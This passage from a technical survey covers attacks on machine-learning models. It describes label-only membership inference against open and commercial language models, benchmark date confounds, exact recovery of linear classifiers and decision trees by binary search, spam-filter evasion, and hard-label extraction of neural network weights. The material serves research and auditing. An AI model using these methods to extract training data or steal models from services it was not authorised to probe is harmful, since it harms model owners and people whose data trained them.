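1. The attacker runs the text through an open model, the surrogate (GPT-2 XL in the main experiments). At each position they record the probability of the true token and the similarity in meaning between the true token and the one the surrogate generates. A small separate model measures the similarity.
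2. They fit a straight line that predicts the logarithm of the probability from the similarity.
3. They send the target model the text's first token, then its first two, and so on. Each time they keep only the next token it generates and measure its similarity to the true one.
4. They use the line to convert these similarities into estimated probabilities, compute the perplexity, and guess "member" if it is below a threshold.

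Similarity and log-probability had an average correlation of 0.765, and the slope of the line was similar on four quite different models, from 3.47 to 3.83, so a line fitted on the surrogate also works for the target. PETAL keeps one token per query because once a model departs from the true text, the later tokens contain little evidence about the original.

The table gives AUCs for Pythia-6.9B on MIMIR, a benchmark made from the Pile, the public dataset Pythia trained on. Members come from the Pile's training portion and non-members from a held-out portion. The last column shows an attack that computes perplexity from the model's real probabilities.

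| Source of the texts | Swapping words | PETAL | Real token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub (computer code) | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| DM Mathematics (exercises) | 0.43 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| PubMed Central | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Wikipedia | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| arXiv | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Hacker News | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Pile CC (web pages) | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

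PETAL did almost as well as the attack that used real probabilities, so hiding the probabilities protected the model very little. But neither attack was strong. Code and mathematics exercises raised PETAL's average AUC, and its average on the other five sources was only 0.59.

He and colleagues also tested PETAL on four open models with WikiMIA, a benchmark of Wikipedia texts. Its AUC ranged from 0.58 to 0.64, and it found between 1.6% and 4.9% of members at a 1% false positive rate. Even at 4.9%, if one candidate in ten is a member, about two thirds of the texts it flags would be non-members. Testing a 128-token text on GPT-3.5 cost only about $0.003, but the attack takes roughly one query per token, so a budget of 40 queries would cover a single text of about 40 tokens.

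### Newer commercial models

PETAL compares texts token by token, so the attacker needs to know how the target model splits text into tokens, which many companies keep private. *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (Yi and Li, 2026) proposes SimMIA, an attack that works on whole words instead. At each position, it asks the model for the next word repeatedly (100 times for open models and 10 for commercial ones) and averages the similarity between these words and the true one. It then repeats this with seven texts that the model never trained on placed in front. Members' scores fall more than non-members' when unfamiliar text comes first, so the attacker treats a large fall as evidence of membership.

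On MIMIR, SimMIA's average AUC was 0.69 to 0.71, depending on model size, compared with 0.54 to 0.56 for the best earlier attack that used only text. To test commercial models, Yi and Li built the WikiMIA-25 benchmark, in which Wikipedia texts about events of 2015 and 2016 count as members and texts about events between March and September 2025 count as non-members. The AUC was 0.87 on Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.76 on GPT-5 Chat and 0.75 on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

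A simpler version of SimMIA counts only how often the generated word exactly matches the true one. It did worse on MIMIR, but reached 0.90 on GPT-5 Chat. This version is the closest to an inspection because it reduces every generated word to a yes or a no. Many of these one-bit answers can evidently add up to evidence of membership. A 32-word text takes about 620 of them, at ten samples per position both with and without the added texts.

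It isn't clear that newer commercial models resist these attacks better. He and colleagues found an AUC of 0.67 on GPT-3.5 but only 0.61 on Gemini 1.5 Flash, and suggested that additional safety training might explain the difference. Yi and Li found mostly higher scores on later models, including 0.78 for PETAL on GPT-5 Chat. However, they used different benchmarks, and in WikiMIA-25 more than eight years separate the members from the non-members. The higher scores may be due more to this gap than to the models.

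### Members and non-members that differ in other ways

Researchers rarely know what a commercial model trained on, so they use its release date or training cutoff to sort texts into members and non-members. A text about an event after the cutoff must be a non-member, and an old Wikipedia article is almost certainly a member. But texts about 2025 mention different people, products and events from texts about 2015. An attack can therefore score well by detecting how recent a text is, even if it finds no trace of the text itself. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) showed that "blind" methods, which never query the model, beat membership inference attacks on benchmarks of this kind.

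One of Yi and Li's experiments fits this explanation. On the original WikiMIA, SimMIA's AUC for 32-word texts was 0.70 when the texts placed in front came from the benchmark's own non-members. It fell to 0.51 with MIMIR's Wikipedia non-members, 0.58 with arXiv papers and 0.56 with GitHub code. Yi and Li conclude that attackers should collect texts from the same domain as the target, but the MIMIR non-members that gave 0.51 also came from Wikipedia. The benchmark's non-members differ from them mainly in describing later events, so SimMIA's success on this benchmark is probably due in part to detecting dates. Dates can't be the whole explanation, since SimMIA also beat guessing on MIMIR, where the split does not depend on them.

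He and colleagues defend date-based benchmarks by arguing that telling old training texts from later ones is useful in practice. That may be true for a publisher checking whether a model was trained on its back catalogue. It doesn't much help a counterparty such as B, which already knows that A's model can't have trained on documents written after its training. B wants to know whether A used one company's archive or a similar archive from somewhere else.

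Research on vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text, has run into the same problem. *LOMIA* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) presents three attacks that use only the model's top prediction. All three assume that a model's output matches a picture more closely, and has lower perplexity, if the model trained on that picture. On three open models and GPT-4o, these attacks were competitive with attacks that use probabilities. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Vision-Language Models* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs only the picture. The attacker repeatedly asks the model to describe the picture and measures how similar the descriptions are, because they vary less for training pictures. Testing small sets of samples together helps, and five samples were enough for an AUC above 0.8 on the open model LLaVA.

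*Revisiting Data Auditing in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that the member and non-member images in the usual benchmarks differ in ways unrelated to training, and that attacks with AUCs above 0.8 fail once researchers remove those differences. *OpenLVLM-MIA* (2025) raises the same concern about images from different periods and images made by AI. LOMIA's scores are therefore hard to interpret without a test on matched images.

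Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Have You Ever Seen Them?*, test whether a person or organisation, rather than a document, appeared in a model's training data. The attacker gives the model a person's name and 20 related names and asks who the person is. The attacker then repeats the question in one of five ways: with different randomness settings, with the related names reordered, with only some of them, with the names added one at a time, or with one replaced by a false clue. If the model learned about the person, its answers should agree. A small classifier, fitted on people known to be in or out of the training data, predicts whether the person was in it. On OpenLLaMA-7B, an open model with public training data, the best version reached an AUC of 0.97, compared with about 0.80 for PETAL. All the methods did worse on organisations.

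The 0.97 is probably too high, because the non-members were not real people. Zhu and Yang joined half of one person's name to half of another's and took the 20 related names from 20 unrelated Wikipedia pages. A real person's related names all came from a single page. A model that had never encountered a particular physicist could still give consistent answers from 20 related names in physics, and would probably give scattered answers to a random mixture. A test on real people absent from the training data would show how much of the score comes from memory.

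PETAL needs whole texts, so in this comparison an AI model wrote them for the invented people, while the members' texts came from Wikipedia. *Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations* (2025) points out that membership attacks and detectors of machine-written text rely on very similar signals. PETAL may therefore have been partly detecting machine writing, which Zhu and Yang acknowledge could have raised its score.

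### The strongest attack on a single pass

All these attacks use little compute, so their weak results might only mean that researchers need better ones. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* with an attack that uses much more compute. They trained over 4,000 language models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters on random samples of C4, a large collection of web text. They drew members and non-members at random from the same pool, so an attack could not separate them by date or topic.

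The attack, LiRA, compares the target model with 128 reference (shadow) models. About half of these were trained on any given text, and the attacker checks whether the target's predictions on that text are more like those of the models that trained on it or those that didn't. LiRA uses token probabilities, so it has more information than a label-only attack.

When the models trained for one pass over a dataset of the recommended size, LiRA's highest AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters. Its AUC was 0.553 for the model with about a billion parameters. Doubling the number of reference models from 128 to 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2%. Many individual predictions could also flip if the target model trained on the same data in a different order.

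Hayes and colleagues regard this as an upper limit for attacks that use less compute in the same setting. The limit may not hold for today's much larger models. In the paper's experiments, larger models leaked more when the training dataset stayed the same size, but not consistently when it grew with the model, as it usually does in practice. Still, a reported AUC of 0.9 on pre-training data for an attack without reference models is a reason to question the benchmark.

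Most records leave only a faint trace in a model because of how it is trained. One model in the study had 140 million parameters and trained on about 2.8 billion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. It could not store them all, so it reduced its errors mostly by learning patterns that many texts share, which help equally with texts it never read. Each document changed the parameters once, along with the others in its batch, and thousands of later changes partly overwrote the effect. The model's later training texts were easier to identify than its earlier ones. Longer texts also tended to be easier, perhaps because they give the attacker more words to test.

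Membership inference works better when a model trains on the same data repeatedly. When Hayes and colleagues trained a 44-million-parameter model once on the full dataset, the AUC was 0.62. When they trained it twice on half the data, for the same total number of tokens, the AUC was 0.74. For a 140-million-parameter model trained for ten passes over the data, the AUC rose from 0.57 after the first pass to 0.80 after the last.

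A document that appears many times in a dataset should also be more exposed, because the model in effect makes several passes over it. But removing duplicates doesn't seem to protect the average document much. When He and colleagues compared Pythia models trained with and without duplicates, PETAL's AUC changed by at most 0.01 on code and Hacker News posts. This average could hide a large change for the few documents with many copies.

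### Fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning records are much easier to identify because the dataset is small and the model trains on it repeatedly. He et al. ran PETAL on two models that other developers had fine-tuned and published. On a medical model based on LLaMA-3.2, the AUC was 0.87, and PETAL found 20.7% of members at a 1% false positive rate. On a smaller model fine-tuned on history texts, the figures were 0.74 and 8.9%. An attack that used the models' actual probabilities did about equally well on both.

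*In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Lu, Chi and colleagues, 2025) uses a different sign of membership. By the end of fine-tuning, a model has little left to learn from the examples it trained on, but could still improve on new ones. The attacker can't train the model further, but can imitate a training step by putting a similar example in the prompt, since language models pick up patterns from their prompts. This example can be a public text on the same subject or an altered copy of the record. If it barely improves the model's prediction of the record, the record was probably in the fine-tuning set.

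With token probabilities, Lu and colleagues' attack reached an AUC of 0.942 on a set of medical conversations, compared with 0.847 for the best earlier method they tested. On a set of news summaries, it found 51.8% of members at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 19.5%. The label-only version replaces the probabilities with similarity in meaning, as PETAL does. It did worse than PETAL in Zhu and Yang's test on people, but that test used a pre-trained model, and Lu and colleagues designed the attack for fine-tuned models.

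This is bad news for developer A, because companies often fine-tune on proprietary data, such as medical, legal or business records. If A fine-tuned its public chatbot on such data, B could run these attacks on the chatbot without using any of its 40 questions, and use the results as side information. For pre-training data, B would get only a weak statistical hint from each document.

### A trace in the model and a copy on disk

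All these attacks use evidence that training has already made less clear. Hayes and colleagues ran LiRA on a 140-million-parameter model, using 128 reference models and real token probabilities. Of the 1,000 texts it ranked as most likely to be members, 713 were. An inspector with access to A's files could search them for the same 1,000 texts and, barring mistakes, classify all of them correctly.

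## How do yes/no answers recover a simple model exactly?

An attacker can try to recover the model itself, as well as look for evidence about single records through membership inference. If the model's rule is simple enough, yes/no answers can reveal it to any precision the attacker wants. The basic tool is binary search, the halving method used to find where the label changed for the hospital's 60-year-old patient.

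### Binary search

Suppose a classifier returns "yes" for every number above a secret threshold, and the attacker knows only that the threshold lies between 0 and 10. The attacker sends 5, and either answer rules out half the range. They then send the midpoint of the remaining range, and repeat. After *k* answers the range is 10/2^*k* wide, so ten answers locate the threshold to within 0.01 and twenty to within 0.00001.

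Choosing the questions can greatly reduce the number needed. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2018) compares binary search with learning from random inputs. Locating a threshold to within a fraction ε of the range takes on the order of 1/ε labels with random inputs, but log₂(1/ε) with binary search. For ε = 0.001, that is roughly 1,000 labels versus 10. A counterparty who could choose the questions could use the same search to find a developer's secret number, such as the size of its model.

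### Two inputs and a hidden line

Suppose a classifier takes two numbers, *x* and *y*, and returns "yes" when 3*x* + 4*y* is greater than 12. The attacker knows that the rule has the form *ax* + *by* > *c*, but not the values of *a*, *b* and *c*.

They set *y* to 0 and search along *x* from 0 to 10. The label for *x* = 5 is "yes", because 3 × 5 = 15. The labels for 2.5 and 3.75 are both "no". After ten labels, the switch from "no" to "yes" must lie between 3.994 and 4.004. Ten more labels along *y*, with *x* at 0, put the other switch between 2.998 and 3.008. The decision boundary is therefore the straight line through (4, 0) and (0, 3), give or take 0.01.

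At the boundary the two sides of the rule are equal, so 4*a* = *c* and 3*b* = *c*. This gives *a* = *c*/4 and *b* = *c*/3, so the weights are in the ratio 3 to 4. Setting *c* to 12 gives the original rule, and setting it to 1 gives 0.25*x* + 0.333*y* > 1, which is the same rule with every number divided by 12.

Multiplying *a*, *b* and *c* by the same positive number never changes whether the left side exceeds the right, so all these versions return the same label for every input. The attacker can therefore use labels to recover the weights only up to a common scale, and cannot learn which version the owner uses by collecting more of them.

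Unlike labels, scores reveal the scale of a model's parameters. Doubling all three parameters of the hospital's model would raise its first patient's probability from 0.73 to 0.88, though the label would still be "fails". An attacker who sees scores also needs far fewer queries. If the two-input rule were a logistic regression, they could recover its parameters, including their scale, from three scores instead of twenty labels. They would convert each probability back into the value of 3*x* + 4*y* − 12. The inputs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) would give −12, −9 and −8. The first value is the constant, and subtracting it from the other two gives the weights 3 and 4.

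### Hundreds of inputs

Each extra input requires one more search. A search to a precision of one part in a million takes about 20 labels, so recovering a linear classifier of 28 × 28 pictures, which has 784 inputs, takes about 15,700 labels. At Amazon's 2016 price of $0.0001 per prediction, the attack would cost less than two dollars.

Searching along the axes can fail. A negative weight puts the switch on the negative side, and an input with a weight of zero has no switch at all. If the threshold *c* is zero, every switch is at the origin and the search reveals nothing about the weights. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) avoids these problems by starting from two inputs with different labels. Its method works like this on the rule 3*x* + 4*y* > 12, with (10, 10) as the "yes" and (0, 0) as the "no".

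1. Change the "yes" input into the "no" input one number at a time until the label switches. (0, 10) is still "yes" and (0, 0) is "no", so *y* affects the label, and raising it pushes towards "yes".
2. Give *y* a weight of 1, since the scale is free. A binary search on *y*, with *x* at 0, finds the switch at 3.
3. Step back from the boundary by 1, to (0, 2).
4. From there, search along *x*. The label switches at 1.333. A change of 1.333 in *x* therefore makes up for a change of 1 in *y*, so the weight of *x* is 1/1.333 = 0.75.

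The result is 0.75*x* + *y* > 3, which is the original rule divided by 4. Lowd and Meek prove that the method finds every weight to within a factor of 1 + ε, using a number of queries that grows polynomially with the size of the problem.

A spammer needs only the lowest-cost change that gets a message through, which is much less than a copy of the filter. For a linear filter with numeric inputs, that change alters only the input with the largest weight relative to the cost of changing it.

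Real spam filters often record only whether each word is present, so a spammer can't search values between 0 and 1. Lowd and Meek show that even deciding whether a given word can ever affect the label is then NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time. A word with a tiny weight might matter only when the weights of the other words add up almost exactly to the threshold. The spammer can still find a message that gets through with at most twice the minimum number of changes. Starting from any altered message that gets through, the spammer keeps undoing changes, or replacing two with one, as long as the result still gets through.

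Lowd and Meek tested this on two filters they had trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. Using 1,000 common English words, the attack took a median of 25,000 queries against one filter and 10,000 against the other. With a 23,000-word dictionary, the medians were 261,000 and 119,000. The disguised messages never needed over 50% more changes than the minimum possible. In 16% of runs on one filter and 28% on the other, the attack could not start because no change to the words in the body switched the label. Each query represents an email to a test account, so a mail provider would have had many chances to notice the attack.

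### What labels cost compared with scores

Lowd and Meek's attacks all used labels alone. Tramèr and colleagues ran Lowd and Meek's method on ordinary logistic regressions and compared it with attacks that use scores. They also tested adaptive retraining, in which the attacker trains a copy on some labelled inputs, gets the original's labels for new inputs about which the copy is least certain, and trains again.

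| Target | Attack | What the attacker sees | Average queries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-class logistic regression | Solving equations | Scores | 41 | Same label on every tested input |
| Two-class logistic regression | Lowd and Meek's search | Labels | about 2,050 | Weights up to scale |
| Two-class logistic regression | Adaptive retraining | Labels | 827 | Over 99% agreement |
| Multiclass logistic regression | Solving equations | Scores | 260 | Same label on every tested input |
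| Multiclass logistic regression | Adaptive retraining | Labels | 26,000 | Over 99.9% agreement |

Hiding the scores made exact recovery of a two-class model about 50 times as expensive, but the 2,050 predictions needed would still have cost about 20 cents.

Later methods use labels more efficiently. Chandrasekaran and colleagues recovered a linear classifier with 64 inputs to an error of 0.0001 from 900 labels. Binary search at that precision takes about 13.3 labels per input, or 850 for all 64, so the method had little room to use fewer. Lowd and Meek's earlier search used 1,879 labels on the same data and left an error of 0.665, though they had not designed it to minimise this measure.

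An explanation can reveal more than all of these labels. Some services return a counterfactual, the smallest change that would have reversed the decision. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) proves that one such answer can reveal a whole linear rule. For the input (0, 0), the nearest point on the line 3*x* + 4*y* = 12 is (1.44, 1.92). The shortest path to a line meets it at a right angle, so the two coordinates are in the same ratio as the weights, 3 to 4, and substituting them into 3*x* + 4*y* gives the threshold, 12. If the service instead measures a change by adding up the changes to each input variable, the smallest change may alter *y* alone, and the attacker may need one more answer than there are input variables. *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries* (2026) compares random labels with and without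 counterfactuals on seven datasets, and finds the largest gap when there are roughly as many queries as input variables, or fewer.

### Decision trees

A decision tree sorts an input by a series of tests, such as "is the income above 40,000?", until it reaches a leaf, which holds a label. Path-finding, the attack by Tramèr and colleagues on these trees, relies on the confidence score that the services they studied returned with each label. The score often differed from leaf to leaf, so the label and score together could often identify the leaf an input had reached.

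The attacker sends a random input and notes the fingerprint. They vary one number in the input at a time, using binary search to find where the fingerprint changes. These changes mark the edges of the leaf, and each new fingerprint identifies another leaf to explore in the same way. This method exactly recovered a 26-leaf tree that predicted loan risk in 1,722 queries. Leaving some fields blank reduced that to 1,150, because the service then answered from partway down the tree.

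The attack works less well when leaves share a fingerprint. One tree, which predicted how people like their steak, had 193 leaves but only 28 distinct fingerprints. Without blank inputs, the recovered tree agreed with the original on 92% of test cases. The attack would do much worse with labels alone, because a two-class tree would then have only two fingerprints. If two neighbouring leaves share a label, the attacker sees no change between them and can miss a test that matters elsewhere in the tree. Tramèr and colleagues did not try their attack on trees with labels alone.

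Chandrasekaran and colleagues did copy trees from labels alone, but they needed many more queries than path-finding. For a tree trained on census records, they used about 244,000 queries, compared with 18,000 for path-finding, and the copy was 80.2% accurate against the original's 81.2%. These figures measure how often each tree is right, not how often the two agree. On the steak data, the copy was right 73.1% of the time and the original only 52.1%, so the two must have disagreed on at least a fifth of the cases, and the copy was not exact. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) reconstructs trees exactly, but it uses counterfactuals instead of bare labels.

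### Copies trained on labels

Adaptive retraining and the label-only attack on trees are examples of a more general approach, in which the attacker collects inputs, has the victim label them, and trains a new model on the result. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), a review of these attacks, distinguishes three goals. Functionally equivalent extraction requires a copy that gives the same predictions as the victim on every possible input. Fidelity extraction requires agreement only on the kind of input the victim was built for. Task-accuracy extraction requires only that the copy do the job well, whether or not it agrees with the victim.

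The search for the line 3*x* + 4*y* = 12 aims at functional equivalence, which training a copy can't normally achieve. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019) shows that randomness in training, including small differences in how graphics chips do arithmetic, prevents a trained copy from matching the original perfectly.

A copy is still good enough for avoiding fees or testing spam, and it is easier to make because the attacker doesn't need to know the form of the victim model and can use ordinary inputs instead of carefully placed ones. But it lacks the original parameters, and its behavior on unusual inputs depends partly on chance.

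Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026), in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, measured how much a copy's behaviour depends on chance. They copied each victim model and then generated thousands of slight variants by randomly switching off parts of the copy. For a chest X-ray classifier, the variants agreed with the victim on about 96% of images, but for between 30% and 74% of images, at least one variant disagreed with the copy. On census data, the variants also differed in how they treated racial groups.

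The 30% to 74% figure overstates the thief's problem, because an image counts as disputed if even one of the 5,000 variants disagrees, and a thief has only one copy. The largest disagreement between the copy and any single variant is more useful. It stayed below 4.4% on the X-rays and was 8% to 10% on income data, even for the mildest variants. At least one of the two attacks also trained on scores, so copies made from labels alone might match even less closely.

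### When exact recovery works

Exact recovery of the two-input rule depended on four conditions, and each is easy to lose.

The attacker must be able to choose inputs, because binary search needs labels at points like 3.994, which no real customer would send. An attacker who has only existing labels learns less, but still something. Otto and colleagues work out exactly which other labels follow from a given set. For example, if (1, 1) is "no" and (2, 2) is "yes", then (3, 3) must be "yes", because a straight boundary can't cross the line through these points twice. Those two labels don't determine the label of (0, 3.5).

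The answers also contained no errors. If the first answer, at *x* = 5, had wrongly been "no", the attacker would have searched between 5 and 10, received "yes" every time, and concluded that the switch was at 5. An attacker can overcome random errors by asking the same question many times and taking the majority answer, as long as the errors are independent. With 40% of labels flipped at random, Chandrasekaran and colleagues still recovered their 64-input classifier, using 36,546 queries instead of 900. Errors that cluster near the boundary do more damage, because binary search asks most of its questions there. When the server used a slightly different model for each answer, labels near the boundary were wrong about half the time and the efficient attacks failed. Averaging the labels of random inputs still worked, but it needed about ten million queries to reach an error of 0.001.

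The attacker knew that the boundary was a straight line. Two crossings determine a line, but the curve *x*²/16 + *y*²/9 = 1 passes through the same two points, and a classifier with that boundary would have returned the same 20 labels. At (2, 2) the straight rule gives "yes" and the curved one "no". A wrong guess about the form can make recovery less accurate even when the model returns scores. Tramèr and colleagues recovered a 530-parameter regression exactly from 530 queries, but when they assumed it was a neural network, ten times as many queries gave only 99.5% agreement. An attacker who is unsure of the form can fit several to the same answers and keep the one that best predicts held-out answers. Deep neural networks are harder to recover because their boundaries bend in many places.

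Finally, the attacker had many more answers than unknowns. A yes/no label carries at most one bit, so locating one crossing to one part in a million takes about 20 labels, however the attacker chooses them. The 15,700 labels used for 784 inputs are close to the minimum at that precision. With 40 labels, the attacker could locate two crossings to one part in a million, or four to one part in a thousand.

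## How far can hard labels recover the weights of a deep network?

Researchers have used only hard labels to recover almost every weight of trained networks with up to six hidden layers. The networks were tiny, with 16 neurons in each hidden layer, and copying one took between 5 billion and 106 billion labels. If a deep network's neurons are of a common type, its decision boundary consists of flat pieces, and an attacker can work out the neurons from the bends between them. Unlike a single straight boundary, this one can't be located with a few binary searches.

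### A boundary made of flat pieces

A neural network passes its inputs through layers of neurons. The layers between the inputs and the class scores are called hidden layers. In the networks these attacks target, each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant (the bias), and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. This rule is called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. A neuron is on when its result is positive and off when it isn't.

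Suppose a network has two inputs, *x* and *y*, and one hidden layer of two neurons. The first neuron outputs *x* when *x* is positive, and the second outputs *y* when *y* is positive. If *h*₁ and *h*₂ are their outputs, the network computes three scores,

A = 0, B = *h*₁ + 2*h*₂ − 4, C = 3*h*₂ − 9,

and returns the class with the highest.

As long as neither neuron switches, the scores are linear, so the boundary between two classes is straight. When *x* is negative, the first neuron is off, and the boundary between A and B is the horizontal line *y* = 2. When *x* is positive, the neuron adds *x* to B's score, and the boundary becomes *x* + 2*y* = 4, which slopes down from (0, 2) to (4, 0). There the second neuron switches off and the boundary turns straight down. The boundary between B and C bends once, at (0, 5).

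The bends at (0, 2) and (0, 5) are on the line *x* = 0, where the first neuron switches, and the bend at (4, 0) is on the line *y* = 0, where the second switches. An attacker who finds enough bends can work out where each neuron switches, which determines its weights apart from their scale and sign.

### From a bend to a weight vector

The basic attack comes from *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024). Its first steps work like this on the small network.

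1. Find a point on the boundary. The label of (−3, 0) is A and the label of (−3, 4) is B, so a binary search between them ends at (−3, 2).
2. Find a second boundary point nearby, such as (−2.9, 2), and keep walking in the same direction. At (−1, 2) the labels just above and just below still differ. At (1, 2) both are B, so the boundary has turned away. A search between these points puts the bend at (0, 2).
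3. Measure the boundary's direction on each side of the bend. To the right, at (1, 1.5), a step of 0.1 in *x* moves the boundary down by 0.05 in *y*. A change in *y* therefore counts twice as much as a change in *x*, and the normal (the direction at right angles to the boundary) is (1, 2). To the left, a step in *x* makes no difference, so the normal is (0, 1).
4. Repeat from new starting points until there are many bends, each with its two normals.

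The attacker must then group the bends by neuron. With two inputs, the bends' positions alone are not enough, because any two points lie on some line. With three inputs, a neuron switches along a plane, and each of its bends is a line in that plane. Two unrelated lines almost never share a plane, so two bends that do probably belong to the same neuron. With 784 inputs, as in the experiments below, the normals at one bend determine 782 of the 783 dimensions of the neuron's switching surface, and a second bend determines the last one.

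In the small network, the line through (0, 2) and (0, 5) is *x* = 0, so the first neuron has weights (1, 0) and a bias of zero, up to scale. As with a linear rule, the scale doesn't matter, because the next layer's weights can make up for it. The sign does matter, because a neuron that outputs −*x* when *x* is negative would switch at the same line but be on where the real one is off.

Carlini and colleagues determine a neuron's sign by walking along the boundary in both directions from one of its bends and measuring the distance to the next bend caused by a later layer. When the neuron is on, later neurons receive one more changing input and tend to reach their own switching points sooner, so the shorter distance is usually on the "on" side. In their test network, later neurons changed only about 1.2 times as fast on the "on" side as on the "off" side. A single bend can easily give the wrong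 sign, so they took a majority vote over 100 to 1,000 bends per neuron.

*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) replaces the walk with a calculation on normals the attacker already has. The normal on the "on" side contains a component along the neuron's weights, which the "off" normal lacks. In the small network, the "off" normal (0, 1) is at right angles to the weights (1, 0) at both bends, so its cosine with them is 0. The "on" normal's cosine with the weights is 0.45 at the first bend and −0.71 at the second.

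In a real network the "off" cosines aren't exactly zero, but they scatter less than the "on" ones once the attacker corrects for distortion by earlier layers. On a network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, this method found 506 of 510 signs in layers 2 to 5 from 50 bends per neuron. The walking method found 337 from the same bends, though it normally needs more than 50 per neuron. Both methods used the exact weights of the earlier layers, which a real attacker would not have.

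An attacker who knows the first layer can compute its outputs for any input and treat them as the inputs of a smaller network. The second layer's switching surfaces are bent in terms of the original inputs but flat in terms of the first layer's outputs, so the attacker can recover the second layer with the same steps and continue layer by layer.

Deeper layers are harder to recover. A first-layer neuron outputs zero when it is off, so the attacker can't use a bend found in that state to learn the weight that the next layer gives the neuron. The attacker needs bends from many regions to recover every weight.

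### Four neurons and 100,000 parameters

Much of this research comes from cryptographers. Like a block cipher, a network alternates a secret linear step with a publicly known nonlinear one, so its weights resemble a secret key that an attacker tries to find by choosing inputs. Carlini and colleagues recount that Baum showed in the early 1990s how to learn networks of up to four neurons from the labels of chosen inputs. In 1993 Blum and Rivest proved that an attacker who must work from given examples faces an NP-complete problem even for a network of three neurons, although their neurons did not use ReLU.

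By 2024, researchers had developed efficient methods for recovering a ReLU network's weights from its raw scores. Several of these researchers described returning only the label as a defence. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) published the first attack that overcame this defence in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*. They report that it took a few hours on one processor core for a network of 10^5 parameters. Carlini and colleagues describe the same experiments as covering only "tiny neural networks with up to four neurons".

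Both descriptions can be accurate, because a first-layer neuron has one weight for each input. With 25,000 inputs, four such neurons have 100,000 weights in total. The number of labels this attack needs grows in proportion to the number of inputs, but doubles with each extra neuron. The computation grows faster still, roughly as *n* × 2^(*n*² + *n* + *k*) for *n* neurons in *k* hidden layers. Four neurons in two layers take about 17 million steps, while 64 neurons in four layers take a number of steps with more than 1,200 digits. The parameter count is therefore a poor guide to how hard a network is to extract. The attack also works only on networks with a single output, which give yes-or-no answers.

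### Nearly a million parameters, with help from inside

Carlini's attack, published at Eurocrypt 2025, needs labels and computation that grow only polynomially, as a fixed power of the network's size. The team tested it on a CIFAR-10 network with 3,072 inputs, 832 neurons in four hidden layers, and 935,370 parameters. They recovered most weights to at least 18 bits of precision and every neuron's sign, although 13 neurons needed a second run. They estimated that the earlier attack would have needed 2^256 steps on this network.

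About 84% of those parameters belong to the first layer, which is the easiest to recover, so here too the total makes the achievement look larger than it is. The test also took several shortcuts, which Carlini and colleagues acknowledge:

- They computed the boundary's normals from the network's own weights instead of searching for them with labels.
- They left out the time needed to group the bends, which they expected to take weeks.
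- They assumed that the attacker had recovered all earlier layers perfectly before starting on the next.
- They fed the sign-recovery step with ready-made bends and normals.

The experiment shows that each step works on a network of this size, but not that an outsider with labels could have carried out the steps in sequence. Carlini's team left that to future work.

They later added a full demonstration, using only labels, on a network with 32 inputs and three hidden layers of 32 neurons. Ito and colleagues object in their 2026 paper that the network was artificial. It was untrained, its hidden-layer weights were exactly at right angles, and its builders had adjusted the biases so that each neuron was on for about half of the sampled inputs. These properties make the sign step much easier because, at some bends, the walk on the "off" side never meets a bend from a later layer. One such bend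 is enough to identify the "on" side without a vote.

Canales-Martínez and Santos (2025) offer another polynomial method in *Extracting Some Layers of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, but it recovers only some of the layers and requires a "contractive" network, one whose layers get narrower.

### Neurons that almost never switch

A neuron produces bends only if it switches, and the polynomial estimate assumes that every neuron switches often enough for the attacker to notice. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, tested this assumption on 20-layer networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of handwritten digits and of clothing, respectively). They looked for the neurons least likely to switch in each layer and found that the probability of such a neuron switching on, or off, fell exponentially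 with depth.

If a neuron is on with probability *p*, two random inputs put it in different states with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). The share of bends that came from a given neuron was proportional to this probability. For a neuron that is on half the time, it is 0.5. For one that is off for only one input in a million, it is about 0.000002, so an attacker would find that neuron's bends about 250,000 times less often.

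Neurons that are always off don't interfere with the recovery because they contribute nothing to the output, but neurons that are always on, which Ito's team calls persistent, feed every later layer. In one test, the researchers left out a single persistent neuron in the ninth layer and tried to recover the tenth. Using more bends reduced the error at first, but then it stopped falling. The error was smaller in wider networks, but an attacker can't change the victim's width.

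They propose to recover a persistent neuron through the layer after it. Suppose the neuron computes 2*x* + 1 and is always on, and a neuron in the next layer computes three times that output minus *y*. The attacker never sees the first neuron switch, so they can't find the 2 and the 1. But they can see that the second neuron switches where 6*x* + 3 − *y* = 0, which is enough to predict the labels as long as the first neuron stays on. The copy has different weights from the original but gives almost exactly the same answers.

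Carlini and colleagues had said that persistent neurons are rare. Their disagreement with Ito's team is partly due to depth, since Carlini's network had four hidden layers and the exponential trend becomes serious only in much deeper networks. Ito's team measured the trend on two small datasets and did not prove that every deep network behaves this way. Their result is still a good reason not to call the attack polynomial without stating the condition about switching.

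### Trained networks, from labels alone

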